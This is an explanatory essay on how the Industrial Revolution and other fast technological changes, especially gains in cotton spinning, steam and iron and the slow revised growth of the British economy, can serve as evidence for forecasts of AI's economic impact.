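# The Industrial Revolution and other fast technological changes as evidence about AI progress

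## What counts as rapid progress, and how a past case becomes evidence

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, as manufacturers replaced hand work with machines and drew more of their power from coal. People who try to forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) usually compare them to those of the Industrial Revolution. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, made this comparison in a joint statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

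The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Nearly 2,000 people signed within days, including Paul Krugman on the political left and Tyler Cowen on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Some signatories work at AI companies. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. The statement is four sentences long and gives no growth rate or way to measure whether one transformation is larger than another, which helps explain how people with such different views could sign it. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to its call for policymakers to steer AI. He drew on the same history, saying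 he was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine.

The comparison is also part of the field's vocabulary. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that left much to judgment, he added a more detailed version. AI would qualify if it met any of these conditions:

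- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It took the form of an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drove such a transition.

An AI system could meet one of these conditions and still lack many human abilities. Karnofsky's definition is about the size of the effect, and he meant a very large one. Open Philanthropy later published a clarification because most readers had pictured something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. Six measures of human well-being and empowerment changed much more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the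 two world wars.

Writers still use the term loosely, so two forecasters can agree that transformative AI is coming but expect quite different things. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some writers call AI transformative if it matches the impact of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, tied the term to growth in world output of 20 to 30 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote Karnofsky's wording but have in mind AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can.

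### Four things people call rapid progress

"Rapid progress" can mean a jump on one measure of a technology, a productivity gain in one industry, faster growth of a whole economy, or wide adoption.

The research group AI Impacts collects sudden technological advances, which it calls discontinuities, and measures each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts their jump in energy released per weight of explosive at about 7,000 years. The group found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness, though it calls that evidence weak. So a jump on one measure need not carry over to another measure of the same device, let alone to an industry.

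Book production is an example of a gain across an industry. AI Impacts estimates that after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe (the years it took for output to double) fell from 104 years to 43. The real price of books also dropped steeply. Printers were getting far more out of their labour and materials than scribes had. But an industry can lift the whole economy only in proportion to its size. The economist Eli Dourado, quoted in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, applies this to AI. He says media makes up perhaps 2 percent of world output, which limits how much even a huge supply of excellent AI-made media could add. If AI doubled the value of everything the media industry produces, world output would get a one-time rise of about 2 percent, which is less than the world economy usually grows in a year.

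Faster growth of a whole economy is rarer. The world economy took hundreds of years to double until around 1700, but by 1900 it was doubling every 20 to 30 years (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). This is a growth acceleration, a lasting rise in the growth rate, which can happen without a sudden leap in the best technology. For instance, world growth sped up between 1900 and 1960 because poorer countries were catching up, while income per person in the leading countries grew at much the same pace as before.

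A technology may become widespread only long after its invention, or before it has much economic effect. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. Many people may also use a technology for only a small part of their work. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites 2024 survey figures showing that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The share of work hours is more relevant to a productivity forecast than the share of adults.

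The talk grew out of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the decisions of people and firms to adopt those products. These move at different speeds and require different evidence. Benchmark scores are evidence about methods. Experiments that compare people working with and without a product test whether it helps them, surveys track adoption, and only economic statistics can reveal a change in output. If a model doubles its score on a coding test, it has become better at coding tests and perhaps at coding, but the score doesn't show whether software companies produce more as a result or whether the economy grows faster.

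### How economists measure growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the doubling time, which is 70 years at 1 percent and about 23 years at 3 percent. The rule is slightly less accurate at high rates. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would double in 2.6 years, but the rule gives 2.3.

It also matters which quantity is growing. Suppose everybody in a country works, and over 70 years its population doubles while its stock of machines and its output both triple.

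| | Start | After 70 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 200 | 1.0% |
| Machines | 100 | 300 | 1.6% |
| Total output | 100 | 300 | 1.6% |
| Output per person | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| Total factor productivity | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.4% |

Total output doubles about every 44 years, but output per person, which is closer to what people can live on, takes about 120. The last row also adjusts for the extra machines. It shows total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Economists usually weight each input by its share of national income. With two thirds for labour and one third for machines, total factor productivity is output ÷ (people^⅔ × machines^⅓). Combined inputs have grown about 2.3-fold and output threefold, so each unit of input yields 31 percent more. Economists often attribute this gain to better technology, although better organisation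 can also raise it.

Forecasts of the world economy depend on the same choice of measure. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, equals the number of people times their average income. Its growth rate has risen enormously over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year for about 150 years. Tom Davidson notes in his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), that the two series lead to different forecasts. He would rely on the steady series for the near term, because its data are better and more recent, and give more weight to the long one as the horizon lengthens.

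### Two arguments from the past

Davidson's long series supplies the evidence for what may be called the acceleration argument. In its bare form it goes like this:

1. Growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900.
2. An economist living a thousand years ago would probably not have imagined how growth could become so fast.
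3. Nobody today understands growth well enough to rule out another rise of the same kind.
4. Therefore growth could rise tenfold again, to around 30 percent a year, and advanced AI might be the cause.

Davidson calls growth at that pace "explosive growth". Each year would bring ten years of ordinary progress, in factories and hospitals as much as in computing. He calls reasoning from the historical record alone the "ignorance story", and he supplements it with theories about why growth sped up and how AI might restart that process. Overall, he put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He also gave at least a 25 percent chance to a slowdown in which, by 2100, the world economy doubles only about every 50 years.

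The rival, the delay argument, starts from single technologies:

1. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise output noticeably.
2. Much of the delay came from people and organisations, who had to change how they worked before the technology paid off.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology like these, one that most industries can use and that prompts further inventions, and its users will have to reorganise in the same way.
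4. Therefore AI will take decades to transform the economy.

Nicholas Crafts, the economic historian who is the standard reference on steam, found that its gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small part of the economy, according to an IMF article on his work (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI's large economic and social effects to unfold over decades. They offer this as a median forecast, without attaching a probability. Restating the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan concede that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace.

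Korinek, one of the organisers of the July statement, accepts the history in the delay argument but rejects its conclusion. When the statement came out, he said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years. He disputes the third premise, that AI will spread the way earlier technologies did. The two arguments could both be right if growth stayed ordinary for thirty years while firms reorganised, then rose far above anything on record.

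### Reference classes

Both arguments depend on a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the current one. The acceleration argument places AI among the rare events that changed the world's growth rate, while the delay argument places it among useful inventions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses three classes. It compares AI to nuclear technology when discussing catastrophic risk, to the Industrial Revolution when discussing work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones when discussing how AI spreads. Each comparison fits some features of AI and leads to a different expectation.

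Critics of the delay argument object to its choice of reference class. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since a slow start is compatible with more than one kind of future.

Even once the class is settled, it may contain very few cases. Karnofsky counted two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years, agriculture and industry, and concluded that it would be a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented or impossible. One case is enough to refute the claim that such transitions never happen, but to estimate how often they happen, a forecaster also needs to know how many opportunities there were. Two events in 10,000 years is a rate of about 2 percent per century, or 0.4 percent for any 20-year period. Counting from 1700 instead gives one event in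 roughly three centuries, which implies a chance of more than one in four per century. Even the longer window leaves the rate very uncertain. If such events strike at random at a constant rate, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 7 percent per century.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 percent, about 25 times the figure from the long count. He based his estimate mainly on detailed conversations with AI researchers about recent progress in their field, and did not try to derive a probability from his two cases.

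The delay argument has a similar difficulty. It predicts what *will* happen from three technologies, all of which were slow. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will match as (matches + 1) ÷ (cases + 2), which here gives four fifths. That leaves a one-in-five chance of a fast exception, and it assumes that AI belongs on the list. Ten slow technologies out of ten would raise the estimate only to 92 percent. A forecaster can learn more by finding out what held the earlier technologies back and checking whether AI faces the same obstacle.

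## Productivity gains in cotton, steam and iron after 1750

Most of the figures quoted for the speed of the Industrial Revolution come from cotton spinning, steam engines and ironmaking. A spinner in the early 1830s produced roughly a hundred times as much yarn in a day as one in the 1760s. If most of that gain came from a single machine, AI forecasters should look for breakthroughs, but if it came from decades of small improvements, they would do better to track the yearly rate of progress.

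### The spinning machines

To make yarn, a spinner draws out a loose rope of cotton fibres, called a roving, twists it so that the fibres grip one another, and winds the thread onto a spindle. In the mid-eighteenth century, a British spinner, usually a woman working at home, did this on a wheel with a single spindle. Her yarn could serve as weft, the thread that runs across a cloth, but it was too weak for the warp, which the loom holds under tension. The economic historian John Munro (2012) explains in *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods* that British weavers therefore used linen for the warp and cotton only for the weft. Indian spinners made finer and stronger cotton yarn, and British cloth could not compete abroad with Indian cloth.

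James Hargreaves of Lancashire built the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. In the version he patented, one person turned a wheel to drive 16 spindles. A wooden clamp held the rovings in place of the spinner's fingers, and a wire worked by foot guided the yarn onto the spindles, according to the University of Warwick's *Cotton and the industrial revolution*. The jenny was cheap, fitted into a cottage and needed no power except the spinner's own, but its yarn was suitable only for weft.

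Richard Arkwright's water frame, which he patented in 1769, stretched the roving between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, and twisted and wound it on spindles in one continuous motion. The yarn was strong enough for the warp, so British weavers could now make cloth entirely of cotton. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul had patented a roller machine in 1738, but the factories they set up to run it went bankrupt. Arkwright made the idea profitable, and in 1771 he opened a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire.

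Samuel Crompton combined the two designs in 1779 in a machine called the "mule" because it was a hybrid. Rollers fed out the cotton while a carriage carrying the spindles moved away, stretching and twisting the yarn. The carriage wound the yarn onto the spindles as it returned. A mule could spin coarse or fine yarn, for warp or weft. In an 1811 survey of the industry, Crompton counted 4.2 million mule spindles, 90 percent of his total. He was asking Parliament for compensation at the time, so he had a motive to undercount the other machines.

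From the 1790s mill owners used water power to drive some of the mule's movements, which let one spinner tend two mules at once. The spinner still controlled the other movements by hand, a skilled and well-paid job. Richard Roberts automated those movements too with his self-acting mule of 1825, and factories eventually ran self-acting mules with as many as 1,600 spindles.

### How much labour the machines saved

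The standard figures for the hours of work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton come from Catling's 1970 book on the spinning mule, which the historian Stanley Chapman drew on in 1972. The table lists these figures with Munro's dates and the productivity gains calculated from the hours.

| Method | Date | Hours per 100 lb | Gain on previous method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian hand spinning | 18th century | 50,000+ | | |
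| Crompton's first mule | 1779 | 2,000 | 25-fold | |
| 100-spindle mule | 1798 | 1,000 | 2-fold | 3.7% |
| Water-powered mule | 1800 | 300 | 3.3-fold | 83% |
| Roberts's self-acting mule | 1825 | 135 | 2.2-fold | 3.2% |
| Modern machinery | 1972 | 40 | 3.4-fold | 0.8% |

The 83 percent figure almost certainly comes from a dating error. Newspaper advertisements show that the average mule on sale already had about 100 spindles in the late 1780s, so 1798 is too late for that row. Ignoring the intermediate dates is safer. Output per hour rose almost 15-fold between 1779 and 1825, or 6 percent a year, doubling about every 12 years. Progress was faster before 1800 (9.5 percent a year) than after.

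A more serious problem with the 25-fold leap at the start is that Catling's hours are for very fine yarn, which nobody in Britain spun before the mule existed (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022, *After the great inventions*). He had to take his starting figure from Indian spinners. Spinners measure fineness by the "count", the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound of yarn. Catling's yarn had a count of 80, while British women at the wheel typically spun a count of about 16. On Catling's figures, an Indian hand spinner made about 1,600 yards of the fine yarn in 12 hours, compared with about 6,700 yards of the coarse yarn for a British woman at the wheel.

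Maw and colleagues made a new estimate from British evidence. They used 1,465 newspaper advertisements for more than 20,000 spinning machines to work out the size of a typical machine in each period, and took machine speeds and worker numbers from manuals and business records. They counted a child as half a worker.

| Machine | Period | Spindles | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of hand wheel |
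|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel | 1760s | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Jenny | 1770s | 16 | 26 | 3 |
| Water frame | 1770s | 48 | 51 | 6 |
| Hand mule | 1770s | 48 | 40 | 5 |
| Hand mule | 1790s | 169 | 141 | 18 |
| Power-assisted mule | early 1830s | 298 | 828 | 103 |

On these figures, the first mule raised output per worker fivefold, and half a century of improvements then raised it another 21-fold. The fivefold figure somewhat understates the gain, because the mule's yarn was much finer than the wheel's. It also depends on how much a woman could spin by hand, which historians dispute. If she could spin a pound a day, as the economic historian Robert Allen believes, a worker using the first mule was only two and a half times as productive as she was.

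The two series differ on the first leap but match closely after it. The mule's rise from 40 hanks to 828 in about 53 years also works out to 6 percent a year. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning* uses the accounts of fourteen spinning firms, which are consistent with this pattern. Mule spinners' output per worker rose fastest between 1790 and 1815. Productivity growth with the semi-automated mule slowed from the 1830s, and the self-acting mule then brought further gains, mainly in coarser yarn.

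Several improvements contributed to the growth after the 1790s. By the early 1830s, the average spinning mule had 76 percent more spindles, each worker tended 39 percent more mules, and each spindle produced 140 percent more yarn, mostly because the machines ran faster. Together, these changes raised yarn output per worker nearly sixfold.

A jenny with 80 spindles did far less than the work of 80 women, which some older histories assumed it could do, because each spindle on the early machines produced at most a quarter as much as the spindle of a hand wheel. Threads broke often, and the machine had to stop while somebody mended them. Arkwright overestimated how quickly output would rise. In 1772 he was confident that each worker at Cromford would soon spin a thousand hanks a day, but the water frames of that decade managed about 50. Sixty years later their successor, the throstle, managed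 about 760, still short of his figure.

Even a small first jump can be a discontinuity. Europeans had spun on wheels since the thirteenth century with few improvements, so a threefold jump may have equalled centuries of progress at the earlier rate. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a report on AI Impacts' search through 37 technological trends, Katja Grace (2020) remarks that a jump is often just the start of faster progress. Spinning fits that description well. According to the historian John Styles, manufacturers had also adapted the cotton-spinning machines to flax, spun silk and two kinds of wool by 1795.

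### Bottlenecks in cloth making

The other stages of making cloth limited the gains from spinning machines. Before cotton could be spun, workers had to clean it, comb it and form it into rovings. One woman could prepare enough for three hand spinners, but a jenny used cotton so quickly that it might need its own preparer. When Maw and colleagues included these workers, the jenny's threefold gain fell to a doubling, from 94 pounds of yarn per worker per year to 187. Preparation had become a bottleneck, a task that limits total output however productive the other tasks become. Arkwright's water-powered carding machine of 1775 relieved it. By 1850 the average worker in spinning and preparation produced about 2,900 pounds a year.

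The bottleneck then moved to weaving. The economic historian Knick Harley broke down the price of a standard piece of cloth for printing, and Munro reproduces his figures, in shillings adjusted for inflation:

| | 1786–90 | 1826–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| Spinning | 23.3 | 2.5 |
| Weaving | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Finished cloth | 40.4 | 9.8 |

The cost of spinning fell by 89 percent and the cost of weaving by about a third. In the late 1780s spinning made up more than half the price of cloth, so cheaper spinning greatly reduced what buyers paid. By the late 1820s spinning made up only a quarter of the price, so even free spinning would have made cloth only about 25 percent cheaper.

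Weaving lagged partly because the power loom, which Edmund Cartwright patented in 1785, was clumsy and broke the warp threads. Hand weavers were also plentiful. Their number more than tripled between the 1790s and the 1830s, to over 250,000. In an unstable market, hiring them when orders rose was cheaper than owning looms that might stand idle. Steam-powered weaving replaced them only in the late 1830s and 1840s, after years of falling pay.

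### Steam engines

Most of the early gains in spinning did not come from steam power. Steam engines were first used to pump water out of flooded mines. A steam-driven cotton mill opened at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire in 1785, but water remained the cheaper source of power for the first quarter of the nineteenth century, according to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*.

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam carried that force to a pump. But the water also chilled the cylinder, so on every stroke much of the new steam condensed while reheating the metal and did no work.

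James Watt's solution, which he patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel. A valve connected it to the cylinder, so the condenser could stay cold and the cylinder hot. Engineers compare engines by the coal they burn per horsepower-hour, the work that one horsepower does in an hour. Approximate figures are:

| Engine | Period | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
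| Early Newcomen engines | 1710s–1720s | 45 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 1770s | 18 |
| Watt's engine | late 1770s | 9 |
| Average Cornish engine | 1840s | 3 |

Watt's condenser halved the coal consumption of the best engine then available. It used less than a third as much coal as an ordinary mine engine, which burned about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour. Smeaton had already cut the coal consumption of the earliest steam engines by 60 percent through better proportions and more careful workmanship, without any new principle. After Watt, engineers in the mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive, made engines about three times as efficient as his. They used steam at higher pressure and shut off the supply early in each stroke, letting the steam already in the cylinder expand and push the piston. From 1811 they also published monthly reports on engine performance, which made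 it easy to see whose design worked best.

Overall, the fuel efficiency of steam engines improved about 15-fold in 120 years, or a little over 2 percent a year, which is a third of the rate in cotton spinning. Watt's engine looks like a discontinuity on this measure. Watt halved coal use again within about five years, which would have taken around 40 years at the pace of improvement between Newcomen and Smeaton.

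### Coke iron and puddling

Iron ore is largely iron combined with oxygen, and a smelter removes the oxygen by heating the ore with carbon. Ironmasters had always used charcoal for this, so the supply of wood limited their output. Raw coal was unsuitable because its sulphur makes iron brittle. In 1709 Abraham Darby successfully smelted iron at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire using coke, which is coal baked without air to drive off most of its impurities.

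Most British ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke only after 1750, when charcoal was becoming more expensive and coke furnaces more efficient. Darby's coke-smelted iron was good for cast pots but hard to refine into the tougher wrought iron that blacksmiths needed, and at first coke saved little money compared with charcoal.

Refining still depended on charcoal. Iron from a blast furnace contains around 4 percent carbon, which makes it hard but brittle, so a refiner has to burn most of the carbon out. Henry Cort's puddling process, patented in 1784, did this with coal. The coal burned in a separate chamber, and only its hot gases touched the iron. A worker stirred the molten metal with a long rod to expose it to the air. As the carbon burned away, the iron stiffened into a pasty lump, which Cort squeezed into bars between grooved rollers instead of hammering. Ironmasters in South Wales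 spent several years getting the process to work reliably.

British furnaces made about 68,000 tons of pig iron in 1788, 125,000 in 1796, 250,000 in 1806 and 680,000 in 1830, a tenfold rise in 42 years, or 5.6 percent a year. Ironworks also grew, by Munro's account, from 350 tons a year to more than 10,000. These figures measure output rather than the labour or fuel each ton required. Output can grow because owners build more furnaces of the same kind, so the rise in iron is not directly comparable with the gains in spinning or steam. The growth in iron output mattered most to other industries. The blog From Poverty to Progress argues that a national railway network needed more iron for rails, wheels, bridges and engines than charcoal furnaces could have supplied at an acceptable cost.

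### Whitney's cotton gin

The American cotton gin is a useful test of whether single inventions create industries. Most cotton grown in the southern United States has short fibres that cling to the seed, which made cleaning it by hand slow. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds. In the conventional account, which Munro follows, American production was negligible before the gin. Exports then rose from 500,000 pounds in 1793 to 120 million in 1820, and the price of raw cotton from the South fell by 75 percent. Munro thinks slavery had been dying out except on tobacco plantations, but the cotton boom made it highly profitable.

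However, American cotton production was already rising steeply before Whitney built his gin. By the usual estimates, it doubled between 1790 and 1792, from a very small base, as planters responded to demand from British mills. The gin probably allowed the boom to continue by removing a bottleneck, but it cannot have caused all of the rise in output.

Whitney's cotton gin was not clearly the largest advance in ginning. AI Impacts estimated that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in how much cotton a person could clean in a day. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seemed to represent more than a thousand years of progress, though the group warned that these jumps might reflect how little is known about earlier gins. A forecaster who used fame to identify discontinuities would probably have chosen Whitney's gin and missed the other two.

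### Why owners adopted machines

Robert Allen argues that Britain led because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, which made machines that replaced workers or burned coal more profitable there than elsewhere. Suppose a machine costs its owner 20 shillings a year and saves 60 days of work. If workers earn 6 pence a day, the machine saves 30 shillings in wages, which is more than it costs. If they earn 3 pence, it saves only 15 shillings and loses money. The same reasoning explains why Newcomen's engine survived despite wasting fuel, since it could run profitably at a coal mine, where fuel cost almost nothing.

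Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on what people knew. He argues that the Enlightenment encouraged scientists and craftsmen to share useful knowledge, and that Britain had an unusual number of mechanics who could turn an idea into a working machine. He distinguishes "macro-inventions" such as the jenny from the "micro-inventions" that improve them, and argues that earlier bursts of invention ended because they lacked micro-inventions. The 21-fold improvement of the mule after 1779 fits this account, since it required mechanics who could build larger, faster and steadier machines.

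Allen's case is strongest on coal. O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, finds nothing convincing against it, but he doubts that high wages explain the spinning machines. Allen's wage records come mainly from men in the building trades of large cities, whereas textile employers often moved work to regions where labour was cheap. Historians would need to know what spinners in different countries earned for the same task to settle the matter, and few such records exist. Munro thinks manufacturers wanted the machines mainly to make better yarn, so that they could compete with Indian cloth in foreign markets, though he admits that other historians do not share his view.

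The best evidence that scarce labour caused owners to adopt machines comes from farming. During the wars with France from 1793 to 1815, the army and navy took more than 10 percent of Britain's men. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, *American Economic Review*, October 2026) examines whether farmers bought more labour-saving machines in the places that lost the most men to military service.

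Their working version, *Fighting for Growth* (2022), sets out the method in detail. They traced recruits' birthplaces through army and navy records and found 4,875 farm machines in sources such as newspaper advertisements for farm sales. Most of the machines, such as threshers and horse rakes, replaced manual work. The others, such as turnip cutters, did jobs that farmers had left undone. Recruitment increased the first kind much more than the second, as would be expected if scarce labour was the cause.

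A simple correlation might still mislead, because places with many recruits could differ in other ways. Voth and colleagues therefore looked at how far places were from deep water. Naval captains had to find their own crews, often by force, and sent small boats ashore to seize men. Large warships needed about 15 metres of water to anchor, so a village close to deep water was more likely to lose men than one beside shallows. The depth of the sea should not itself affect how useful a threshing machine was. In Norfolk, the district of Smithdon lay 2.4 kilometres from deep water, while the district of Clackclose lay 39 kilometres from it. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and Smithdon had 14 labour-saving machines while Clackclose had 7.

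Across all coastal districts, an increase of one standard deviation in naval recruitment (a typical difference between places) raised the number of labour-saving machines by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on other machines. Distance to deep water did not predict army recruitment or the location of the main commercial ports, which makes it less likely that trade explains the result. These estimates are several times larger than the simple correlation of 0.2. Voth and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to incomplete records, since they could trace only about a third of the sailors in their sample to a parish in England or Wales.

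The number of machines rose more after recruitment where at least two young men had trained in trades such as watchmaking or metalworking, though the published article says only that the effect "appears to be larger" where skills were abundant. Allen's and Mokyr's explanations may therefore both be right, with scarce labour giving farmers a reason to buy machines and local craftsmen making them practical.

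The study suggests that two places with access to the same technology may adopt it at very different speeds. The cost of the workers AI would replace and the supply of people who can install and adapt it are therefore relevant to any forecast of AI adoption. Because the study is about the adoption of farm machines, it cannot show that high wages led Hargreaves to invent the jenny, which replaced women's work.

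Farmers kept their threshing machines after the soldiers and sailors came home. Voth and colleagues also examined 306 threshers that makers entered in agricultural competitions between 1841 and 1872. Entries from counties that had adopted more threshers during and after the wars processed more grain per worker, which suggests that local mechanics had learned from the machines already in use.

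## Why the British economy grew slowly while its machines improved quickly

British cotton spinners' output per hour rose about 6 percent a year between 1779 and 1825. Over roughly the same period, output per person in the whole economy rose by about a third of 1 percent a year. The industries with the new machines were too small to raise the national figure much, and a fast-growing population had to share a fixed amount of land. Historians were slow to see the size of this gap because early estimates of national growth were too high.

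### How historians lowered the growth figures

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national output that seemed to confirm the traditional story of a sudden take-off. They dated the take-off to about 1785 and estimated that output per person then grew more than three times as fast as it had on average earlier in the century.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, working separately, found that these estimates exaggerated the change. Part of the problem was an index of industrial output by Walther Hoffmann, who had no figures for a group of industries together about as large as cotton. *British and European Industrialization* (Harley 2013) explains that Hoffmann's method in effect gave these industries cotton's growth rate, so cotton counted twice.

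Suppose industrial output starts at 100, with 10 from cotton, 10 from the unmeasured industries and 80 from everything else. Over 40 years, cotton output grows tenfold and the other industries' output doubles, which brings the total to 280. A statistician who assumes the unmeasured industries grew as fast as cotton gets a total of 360, and estimates annual growth at 3.3 percent instead of 2.6 percent. If the statistician knows the correct final output and works backwards using this overstated growth rate, they get a starting output of 78 instead of 100.

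Historians had much better figures for the mid-nineteenth century than for the mid-eighteenth. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) calculated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. Given the later figures, industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as historians had assumed.

Crafts revised Deane and Cole's figures for the whole economy, partly because they had used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into quantities of goods. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) reports that he cut their estimate of the rise in output per person between 1760 and 1831 from 87 percent to 29 percent. On Crafts' figures, growth in output per person barely accelerated, from 0.31 percent a year in 1700–1760 to 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. Growth in total output rose from 0.69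 to 1.32 percent a year, almost entirely because the population was growing faster.

In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors rebuilt the national figures back to 1270 by adding up the output of different parts of the economy. Their results support the revision, and suggest that growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century was slightly slower still. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) combined these results with newer estimates of hours worked, and found that total factor productivity grew only 0.19 percent a year between 1801 and 1830, compared with the standard 1981 estimate of 1.3 percent. Crafts warns that the figures for hours are not very reliable. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) found that productivity growth then rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 percent a year from 1830 to 1860.

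Economists can check these results without measuring output, by comparing what producers pay for inputs with what they charge for goods. If wages, rents and the cost of capital all rise 5 percent a year while the price of goods rises 2 percent, producers must be getting about 3 percent more from each unit of input every year. *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* applies this method to 1770 through 1860. It also points to slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800.

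### Why fast-improving industries added so little

If an industry makes up 8 percent of national output and its productivity grows 3 percent a year, it adds 0.24 percentage points (0.08 × 3) to national productivity growth. At that rate, if nothing else improves, national productivity will take almost 300 years to double.

Now suppose the industry expands to 25 percent of output while its productivity still grows 3 percent a year. It then adds 0.75 percentage points to national productivity growth, which has tripled even though no machine is improving faster than before.

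Such a shift takes a long time. Wrigley cites a calculation by Joel Mokyr in which a modern sector starts with 10 percent of the economy and grows 4 percent a year, while a traditional sector has the other 90 percent and grows 1 percent. Working it through gives these figures:

| Year | Modern sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 25 | 19% | 1.6% |
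| 50 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 75 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 67% | 3.0% |

The overall growth rate more than doubles over the century, though neither sector's growth speeds up. The example leaves out prices, which usually fall in an industry that improves quickly. The industry's share of spending then rises only if buyers increase their purchases by more than the price falls. British cotton producers achieved such an increase largely by selling abroad.

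The economic historian Gregory Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, a chapter of lecture notes, broke down British productivity growth between 1760 and 1860 by industry:

| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Share of workers in 1861 | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning and weaving | 2.5% | 11% | 0.22 |
| Iron, steel, steam engines and railways | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.04 |
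| Canals, roads and ships | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.11 |
| Agriculture | 0.64% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Everything else | about 0 | 64% | 0.02 |
| Whole economy | | 100% | 0.55 |

Textiles supplied about 40 percent of the total productivity gain. Iron, steam and railways improved slightly faster but employed so few people that they added less than farming did. Almost two thirds of workers were in sectors with practically no productivity growth. D. N. McCloskey had earlier started from Deane and Cole's high national total, found that the famous industries could not account for it, and concluded that technological change had become pervasive. With the lower total, the famous industries, transport and farming account for nearly all of it.

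Clark thought that even these figures overstated farming's growth. Using rents, wages and food prices, he estimated that agricultural productivity grew only 0.2 percent a year over the century. This correction lowered the estimated growth of output per person between 1760 and 1860 from 65 percent to 31 percent. The effect is so large because, if farming grew slowly, it must have been a larger share of the economy at the start, and the fast-growing industries a smaller share.

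His correction implies that farm output per head of population fell by more than half between 1700 and 1851. This is puzzling because incomes were rising, and people with more money generally bought more food. Part of his answer is that farmers in 1700 also supplied wool, flax, hides, firewood and fodder, so a fall in farm output per person need not mean an equal fall in food.

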